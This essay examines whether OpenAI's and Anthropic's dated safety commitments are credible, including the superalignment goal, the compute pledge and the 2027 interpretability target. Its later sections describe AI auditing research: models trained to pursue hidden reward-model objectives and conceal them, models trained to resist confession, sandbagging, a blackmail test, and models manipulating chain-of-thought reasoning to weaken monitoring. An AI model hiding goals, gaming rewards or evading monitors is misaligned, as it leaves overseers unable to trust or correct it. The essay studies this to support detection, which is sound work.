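# Are AI companies' public deadlines for safety research credible, and how can they be tracked?

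## What is a dated safety commitment, and what makes one credible?

A dated commitment is a public statement that a named organisation will do something by a specific date. Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have attached dates to safety policies, tests, security projects and, occasionally, solving open scientific problems. The dates matter because the safety work is unfinished while the models keep improving. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control an AI system much smarter than people, and that such a system could arrive within the decade. A control method would be too late if it came after the system it was meant to control, so outsiders have good reason to ask whether a company will meet its date.

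The credibility of a dated safety commitment depends largely on what the company promised. In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government announced the agreement in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In July 2023, OpenAI had set itself the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, by July 2027. Alignment means getting AI systems to follow human intent, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person.

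A company that reached the French summit without a policy was at fault, because it controlled everything needed to write one, including staff, discussions between departments and a decision by its leaders. A company that reaches July 2027 without a solution to alignment may have neglected the problem, or it may have put its best people on it and found it harder than they expected. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless they know how many researchers and how much computing power the company devoted to the problem, and for how long.

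### Four kinds of commitment

A company can produce a deliverable, such as a policy, by deciding to, but a research outcome, such as a solution to alignment, depends on discovery as well as effort. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of dated safety targets, includes one of each, both from 19 February 2026. The first was an internal report on data retention, due on 1 April, which the company was "highly confident" of finishing. The second, due on 1 January 2027, was a method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding them. The company had only "moderate confidence" in meeting this target, explaining that "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict".

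Companies also pledge resources. Along with its four-year goal, OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Such a pledge should be the easiest kind to keep, because the company fully controls whether it does so, but it is also among the hardest to check. OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had or how much it would provide each year, so it could have provided none in the first year and still claimed that it would do so later. By May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work had told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the allocation.

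A threshold commitment has a trigger instead of a date. The company promises to have safeguard Y in place, or stop, if a model reaches capability X. Not even the company knows in advance when the deadline will fall, because it depends on how fast the models improve. Companies make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will test advanced models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what safeguards they will apply. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), the evaluation nonprofit METR counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the policies had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

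The oldest framework is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers of safeguards that grow stricter as models grow more dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3, with filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, for relevant models in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, according to its post introducing version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025), described the whole policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

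One document can contain several kinds of commitment. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, combines a deliverable (publish the policy) with a threshold commitment (do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the limits). A company can keep one and break the other, so a single verdict on whether it "kept the Seoul commitments" would hide which one it broke.

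### Commitments, goals, forecasts and aspirations

Companies choose the verbs in their safety commitments with some care. A useful example is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Nobody programs a model's answers by hand. Training produces billions of numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do. They have traced, for instance, how "Dallas" activates an internal representation of Texas, which together with "capital" leads the model to "Austin".

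Amodei describes a "long-run aspiration", with no date, for a sort of brain scan that would catch lying, power-seeking and other faults in a model. Anthropic also has a "goal" that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei "would bet strongly" that interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. The bet is a forecast, while the goal is what the company is trying to achieve, and people often set goals they would not bet on meeting. The bet and the goal don't contradict each other, since they describe slightly different achievements, but it would be a mistake to read 2027 as Amodei's best guess.

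A company that makes a commitment, rather than only setting a goal, takes on an obligation and accepts that others may blame it if it fails. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, commits the company to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. But Anthropic describes the dated targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on, as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". In 2023, OpenAI similarly called its four-year target a goal and warned that success was not guaranteed.

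Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy's commitments are not really commitments either, and that almost none of them now constrains a decision to release a model. He is right that Anthropic can free itself from them. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions between February and July 2026, the latest being 3.4. But Anthropic still has to take any change to the board and publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences, so an outsider can at least see what it took back.

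### What makes a promise believable

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from such messages. Its standard example fits a deadline fairly well. Suppose a company knows its true chance *p* of finishing on time, while the public knows only that *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants an accurate estimate of *p*. The company wants the public's estimate to be higher than *p* by an amount *b*, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the public's estimate and the one that side prefers.

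Exact honesty then breaks down. If the public took announced figures at face value, the company would add *b* to each of them; the public would see this coming and stop taking them at face value. Only coarse messages survive. The number *N* of distinct messages that can carry information has to satisfy

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.1, *N* is at most two, and the company can convey only whether its chance is below or above 30%. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the public learns nothing from the announcement. AI companies have reasons to want the public to be more confident than the facts justify, since confident safety plans help with recruits, customers and regulators. By this reasoning, two labels such as "moderate confidence" and "highly confident" may be about as many as a company can credibly use without supporting evidence. However, the model covers only a single announcement. A company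 that publishes many dated statements can earn or lose a reputation if someone tracks whether they come true.

Crawford and Sobel's problem concerns what the company knows now, but a promise also raises doubts about what the company will want when the date arrives. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise becomes believable when the promiser gives up the option of breaking it, or arranges to be worse off for breaking it, and when the other side can see whether it was kept. He also suggested dividing a large promise into a series of small ones, so that at each step the value of being trusted next time exceeds the gain from cheating. OpenAI's announcement of its four-year goal included no dates for intermediate steps.

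James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a state can make a signal of resolve costly. It can sink costs, bearing them now whatever happens later, or tie its hands, so that it bears a cost only if it backs down. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause looks like a sunk cost, because the company presumably loses sales that it will not get back. The size of the loss is hard to judge, because outsiders do not know when Anthropic would otherwise have released the models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but a company's account of its own sacrifices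 is cheap talk until someone else can measure them.

A company can use a public deadline to constrain itself, but the constraint can be weak. Anthropic has acknowledged that falling short of its roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). That damage to its reputation depends on people noticing the miss.

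These points give four tests of a commitment's credibility: whether the company controls the outcome, whether outsiders can see it, whether the company set the criteria beforehand, and what consequences breaking the promise would have.

| Promise | Control | Visibility | Criteria | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy by the French summit | Full | Full | Required contents, no standard of quality | Bad publicity |
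| Solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027 | Partial | Published research only | Loose | Low, since OpenAI called it a goal |
| Give alignment 20% of computing power | Full | Almost none | No total, no schedule | Bad publicity, if insiders talk |
| Match outside jailbreak hunters by January 2027 | Partial | Through Anthropic's own account | Specific | Bad publicity |
| Train or deploy no dangerous model without safeguards (RSP, 2025) | Full over stopping, partial over the safeguards | Partial | Thresholds open to dispute | Bad publicity, possibly legal trouble |

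The criteria for success deserve the closest reading. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that solving alignment would include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. That is a demanding test, but OpenAI did not say whose judgment would count or how many people had to be convinced. Anthropic's jailbreak goal had a better test, a report comparing the company's own findings with those of its bounty hunters. But Anthropic both wrote the report and judged the result, so even with a precise test, readers still have to trust the company. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-set capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that no test could settle whether models clearly near a threshold had crossed it.

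A company that makes a threshold commitment can always stop development, but it may be unable to build the safeguard that would let it continue. For its highest tiers, Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. A company that cannot build the safeguard must either accept an expensive pause or revise its promise. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to delay development only if it has clear evidence that it leads the field, or if it has strong evidence that all its close rivals can show their risks are contained and it has yet to match them.

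Most of these promises are voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. But METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

### Predicting the work and speeding it up

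Announcing a deadline can make work finish sooner even if the company misses the date. If a project would take five years without a public deadline, and the company announces two years and finishes in three, the date was a poor prediction but the announcement saved two years. A deadline can also be accurate without speeding up the work, as when a company promises a report for June and the draft is already nearly done.

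Anthropic defends its deadlines mainly by arguing that they speed up the work. Many of its goals require departments to cooperate across reporting lines, and in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function". It says its scaling policy did this for the ASL-3 safeguards. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, similarly argues that a company that announces a good action becomes more likely to take it, and that others may follow. This is plausible and fits Fearon's account of tied hands. But the evidence is mostly Anthropic's own testimony, with no comparison to show how fast the work would have gone without a public promise.

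Anthropic does not think a date always helps. In May 2026 it declined to set a new dated goal for data retention, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving well enough. Deadlines can also lower the quality of the work. Anthropic's first scaling policy required new evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

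A tally of deadlines met and missed therefore measures only how well the dates predict when work will be finished. A company can improve its tally by promising work it has almost finished, and it will then look better than one that sets difficult targets and gets more done because of them. Finding out whether the dates speed up the work requires comparing staff and budgets before and after an announcement, or comparing dated projects with similar undated ones. Companies seldom publish the figures needed for these comparisons.

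## Has OpenAI kept its dated research goals?

Outsiders know more about the staff and computing power behind OpenAI's superalignment project than about most dated safety efforts, because people close to the team talked to reporters. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. It does not seem to have announced that it was dropping the July 2027 date, but its main statements on alignment since then contain no date. In October 2025 it set another dated research goal, an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it says it met.

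### The superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI planned to have AI do much of the alignment research. In the 2023 announcement, the company said it would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. It would then run this system on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

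For this to work, someone has to align the automated researcher first. OpenAI proposed to train it using other AI systems to check work too difficult for people to judge. Researchers would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them.

In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. But a source quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said that a shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

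By then the team had also lost its main protector, Sutskever. As a member of OpenAI's board, he voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn's sources said that he no longer helped direct the team after that, and that nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

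OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). That explanation is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 statement that it expected many teams to contribute. But researchers kept leaving, and in August Fortune (2024) named eight more who had gone, including another cofounder, John Schulman.

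In their response to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on theoretical methods for controlling future, more powerful ones, according to Kahn. The 2023 plan, by contrast, had been almost entirely about those future models.

### What happened to the 20%

Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the superalignment team received far less than 20% in OpenAI's quarterly computing budget reviews, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Five of them said the shortage worsened after the fight over Altman's firing, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

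Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the 20% meant, and one source said the team itself never found out. It could have meant 20% of the July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or 5% a year, adding up to 20%, which would be a quarter as much computing. It could also have allowed OpenAI to give the team 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, in which case OpenAI would have to provide almost nothing before July 2026.

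Some readers thought the pledge was even bigger. The South China Morning Post left the words "to date" out of its summary, so the 20% could seem to include computing power that OpenAI had yet to acquire. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira wrote only that the team would get 20% of the company's computing resources. If OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold by 2027, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be 2% of the total rather than 20%.

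If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI had broken the most generous versions of the pledge by May 2024. The sources said only that the team never got anything close to 20%, so we can't tell from their account whether OpenAI had broken the 5% version.

In July 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI answered that it was still keeping the pledge, and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. Altman repeated this in a public post on 1 August, saying OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

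This answer is partly fair, because the 2023 announcement promised the computing power to superintelligence alignment and did not say that one team would get all of it. But OpenAI had also written that the new team's work was in addition to the company's existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products like ChatGPT. Altman's wording allowed the company to count that existing work toward the 20%. This changed a promise of new resources for an unsolved problem into one about computing power for all safety work, which OpenAI might already have been close to keeping.

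Without a published total, outsiders could check this only by asking insiders, who had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that allowed it to take back their vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was removing it. But it was in force for most of the time when an insider could have warned the public that the computing power wasn't arriving.

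### Is the July 2027 goal still alive?

The goal is formally still in force. Its date has not yet come, and in September 2026 the original announcement was still on OpenAI's website, with no note that the company had changed or withdrawn the goal. But OpenAI has acted for some time as if the goal no longer existed.

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) presented research plans that included dates for two levels of automated researcher. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, then discussed safety for several minutes. He called value alignment, meaning what an AI system fundamentally cares about, the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence. He said it was "definitely not solved yet" and did not say when it might be. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* also reported dates for the automated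 researchers but none for the safety work.

OpenAI did the same thing nine days later in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. It also wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this "requires more technical work".

The clearest evidence came in September 2026, when OpenAI admitted in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it did not yet know how to safely reach "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). This differs slightly from the 2023 problem, because a company might know how to align one very capable system without knowing how to keep a long chain of successors aligned. But full RSI is the most obvious route to superintelligence, and a company that had solved the core technical challenges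 of aligning superintelligence would be unlikely to describe its position this way.

One of OpenAI's main safety tools had also become less reliable over the year. In the livestream, Pachocki was optimistic about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. By September 2026, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The newest models could manipulate this reasoning, and could do some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

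OpenAI's own plans give another reason to doubt the July 2027 date. In 2023 it intended to build an automated alignment researcher first and then use it to solve alignment by that date. It now aims to have a full automated AI researcher, which it says could also work on alignment, by March 2028, eight months after the original deadline. The 2027 goal may still be reachable, since an earlier and less capable system could do part of the work, but OpenAI has not explained how the two dates fit together.

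This amounts to a silent drop, because OpenAI stopped mentioning the commitment without announcing a withdrawal or saying whether it had met it. A formal withdrawal would have been more useful, since governments and other companies can plan for a missed deadline much better if they hear about it early. In a footnote to the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said that if it could not be highly confident in its solutions, it hoped its findings would help the wider community "plan appropriately".

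### The automated research intern

When OpenAI announced its next research goals in an October 2025 livestream, Pachocki said the company might be quite wrong about the dates, and Altman added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first of these goals.

OpenAI had described the intern in several ways by then. In the livestream, Pachocki spoke of quite capable AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers by using a lot of computing power. Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that companies use for AI. Neither said what tasks the intern would have to do. Pachocki was more precise in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, describing a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI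 is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

| Date | Tasks | Role of people | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Intern-level" research work that speeds up OpenAI's researchers | Not stated | None |
| March 2026, in Heaven | A small number of specific problems, with tasks that would take a person a few days | People delegate, and the system works by itself | None |
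| September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | People direct the work | OpenAI's own measurements |

The task length stayed the same between March and September, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but the description of the system's independence changed. Heaven wrote that the intern would work on problems "by itself", while OpenAI's final definition has it working "under human direction". The change may be smaller than it looks, because "by itself" was Heaven's phrase and a human intern also works under direction. OpenAI never set a success rate. A system that completes a three-day task once in ten attempts can in one sense carry out such tasks, but it would make a poor intern. OpenAI also did not return to Altman's figure for GPUs.

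Strong evidence shows that OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems after attendance fell.

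OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was below people's total working time. The new figure measures how long the agents run, regardless of what they produce. A researcher who runs four agents at once for six hours uses three agent-workdays, even if only one agent finds anything useful. Kahn nevertheless presents the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

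OpenAI's figures on success are more relevant to the goal. It used another AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding uncertain results. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The intern has to handle some tasks of a few days, and OpenAI wrote that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

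OpenAI probably met the goal as it finally defined it. Someone who read Heaven's article and expected the intern to work for days without help would have better grounds for calling it a miss. The press mostly repeated the company's verdict. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* included OpenAI's definition and Altman's earlier words but did not discuss whether they matched.

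### What is due in March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki described it in the livestream as "fully automated" and able to deliver larger research projects autonomously. Heaven reported that it would consist of many agents working together on problems too large or complex for people. In September 2026, however, OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision". That supervision could range from a yearly review to daily correction, and a system that needed daily correction would not be fully automated in any ordinary sense.

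OpenAI is still far from the goal. In March 2026, Pachocki did not yet trust AI to "take the reins and design the whole thing", as The Decoder reported from the same interview. OpenAI's figures from September are consistent with his view. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. If agents are doing most of the planning by early 2028, and finishing long projects with few interventions, OpenAI will have a good case that it met the goal. The case would be stronger if OpenAI said beforehand how much planning and how few interventions it has in mind.

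OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough, and it paused some training in the summer of 2026 for that reason. If it misses its March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher because it is waiting for safeguards, it will have kept that promise, but a tally of deadlines would count the delay as a failure.

### Are capability deadlines kept better than safety deadlines?

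OpenAI has done better on its capability goal so far. Money is an obvious explanation. Pachocki told Heaven that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a very early version of the automated researcher, so progress toward the research goal also improves a product. OpenAI also has a competitive motive. According to The Information, many researchers believe that the first company to reach recursive self-improvement will be very hard to catch.

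At 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year for the median researcher, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are lower, since these figures use the prices it charges others. Even so, it was clearly willing to give its researchers a great deal of computing power, while the superalignment team had trouble getting chips at all.

The 20% pledge is the best evidence that priorities mattered, because OpenAI only had to assign chips it already had. Nobody knows whether the full amount would have been enough for the team to find a solution.

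Measurability also matters. A manager can see whether an agent finished a coding task, but to show that it has solved superintelligence alignment, OpenAI would have to convince a community of researchers that its solution works for systems that don't exist yet. Some safety research is easy to measure, though, and progress on it can be quick. Leike now works at Anthropic, where he, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents did better than human researchers on this problem. The superalignment team had studied much the same problem in 2023, and the agents are an early, narrow version of the automated alignment researcher it had hoped to build.

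The goals also differed greatly in difficulty. In October 2025, Pachocki estimated that OpenAI's models could do tasks that take people about five hours, and he said an intern was "actually quite close". If "a few days" means three working days, or 24 hours, the length of task had to double a little more than twice in about ten months. It had already been growing rapidly for years, so OpenAI was extending a trend. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in 2023 that aligning superintelligence would need scientific and technical breakthroughs, and it gave itself four years to make them. A company should usually meet a ten-month deadline for something it can nearly do already, whether the goal concerns safety or capability.

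All these explanations predict the same result in these two cases, so the cases can't show how much each one contributed. A safety goal that was easy to measure and nearly finished would be more informative, as would a capability goal that depended on a breakthrough.

Two cases are also too few to establish a success rate. If companies kept half of all their deadlines, for safety and capability alike, a kept capability goal would still appear next to a missed safety goal a quarter of the time. If we start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then see one success, we can be 95% confident only that the rate lies between about 16% and 99%. After one miss, the range is about 1% to 84%, so the two ranges largely overlap. The superalignment goal also can't be counted as missed until July 2027.

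People also remember these two goals because they are famous. When Altman said that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before, he did not list them, and some may well have been capability goals. Estimating how often OpenAI meets its dated goals would require a list of every one it has set, including the embarrassing ones.

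## How would anyone know whether Anthropic met its 2027 interpretability goal?

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not say how anyone would check. Like OpenAI's plan to solve alignment, the goal is a loosely worded research outcome. It is easier to test, though, because researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it.

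### What the wording leaves open

"By 2027" may mean before the year begins, which leaves less than four weeks as of early December 2026, or before it ends. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets exact dates for its targets, such as 1 January and 1 July 2027, but Amodei didn't specify one for this goal. It therefore seems fair to allow the company until 31 December 2027.

"Model problems" could cover a wide range of things. Amodei wants his brain scan to reveal faults like lying, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. If the 2027 goal is as broad, it is hard to say what "most" means. Suppose a model has nineteen harmless oddities and also sabotages safety research. Few people would call a method successful if it found every oddity but missed the sabotage, even though it would have detected 95% of the problems.

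"Reliably" could describe a method's average performance or its worst performance. A method that catches 90% of the flaws in models that don't hide them and 20% in models that do would average 55% if the two groups were equally large, but it would still fail on the models that people worry about most. Amodei also doesn't say whether interpretability has to find the problems alone or can be combined with behavioural testing, in which researchers give a model tasks and study what it does. This matters because behavioural methods performed best in the largest comparison described below.

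Amodei's bet on an "MRI for AI" in five to ten years is about a more capable tool than a detector, which only has to flag problems. He compares the mature version to a medical scan that also guides treatment and then shows whether it worked.

The two dates may also have different origins. Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems without understanding them. So 2027 looks like the date by which he thought people would need the tool, while his estimate of five to ten years came from the field's rate of progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* uses the later date as the companies' projection. The later date is safer to plan around, because a date based on need doesn't show whether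 the work will be ready by then.

### How researchers test detection

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real model, so researchers build models with known flaws. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, a "red team" gave a model a hidden objective and "blue teams" tried to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, an AI system that rates answers during training.

The red team first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

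*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the motive. Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But all four teams examined one model with one motive, so the result doesn't show what share of different flaws they would have found. Interpretability alone also doesn't explain the teams' success. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier successes at this task depended on access to the training data, which contained the fake study. A company can search its own training data, but a real flaw may not come from any particular set of documents.

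Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess.

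The auditor was an AI agent that investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, and it did not examine the target's internals.

Interpretability tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes they helped a great deal. The sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often match to concepts. With it, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in eight of sixteen runs, compared with one of sixteen using chat alone. But with each of two black-box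 tools, which do not use a model's internals, the agent found the same bias in fifteen runs.

This counts against the 2027 goal, but not conclusively. The auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often used its tools badly. A stronger auditor might learn more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an exercise in which auditors without access to the models' internals failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests, so behavioural methods have gaps too.

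Researchers also need to confirm that a planted flaw is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen AuditBench models before using them, requiring each to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. The paper's own detection method worked on all seven. An auditor who reported no flaw in one of the other six might have had little to find.

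### Reading a model's activations as text

Anthropic's main new auditing tool of 2026 is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns a model's activations into readable text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes words. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model. One, the verbalizer *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training reduces the average of

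‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. A description that leaves out something important should make the rebuilt activation less accurate, so the verbalizer learns to include it. The NLAs in the paper recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep them readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. The descriptions still contain many false claims about the text the model is processing. They are more accurate about general themes than about details, and claims that recur at several points in a text are more likely to be true.

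In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers gave NLAs to an AI agent and had it audit the model from the 2025 exercise, this time without the training data. The agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without NLAs. This is an advance because the agent could read the motive from the model itself rather than finding the documents that had caused it, but detection is still far from reliable.

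Repeating the audit would help. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Someone would then have to pick the correct report out of ten. That may be feasible, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis about a model is much easier than thinking of it. But attempts on the same model probably aren't independent, and if a flaw leaves no readable trace, all ten will miss it.

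Anthropic also used NLAs on real models before their release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, researchers rigged the model's calculating tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate interpretability method supported this explanation.

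In both cases, researchers had already noticed the strange behaviour, and the NLA helped them explain it. Finding a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is a better example of detection. This suspicion matters because it may make the model behave better than it would in ordinary use. NLAs detected signs of it on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of a sample of real conversations.

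No one can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure indirectly. When they made test prompts more realistic, the measured suspicion generally fell or stayed the same, as it should have. They warn that 20% on this measure does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. On one test that gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model expressed openly. The researchers had applied it to only fifty points in each long response and had mostly missed the relevant passage.

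Reading every point would take a lot of computation, because an NLA writes hundreds of words for each activation. Its developers consider it impractical to read every point in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and AI agents often produce longer ones.

### Why finding planted flaws is not enough

Suppose Anthropic plants 20 different flaws and its auditors find 15, a detection rate of 75%. With only 20 flaws, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so the true rate for flaws of this kind could be barely above half, even though 75% sounds like "most".

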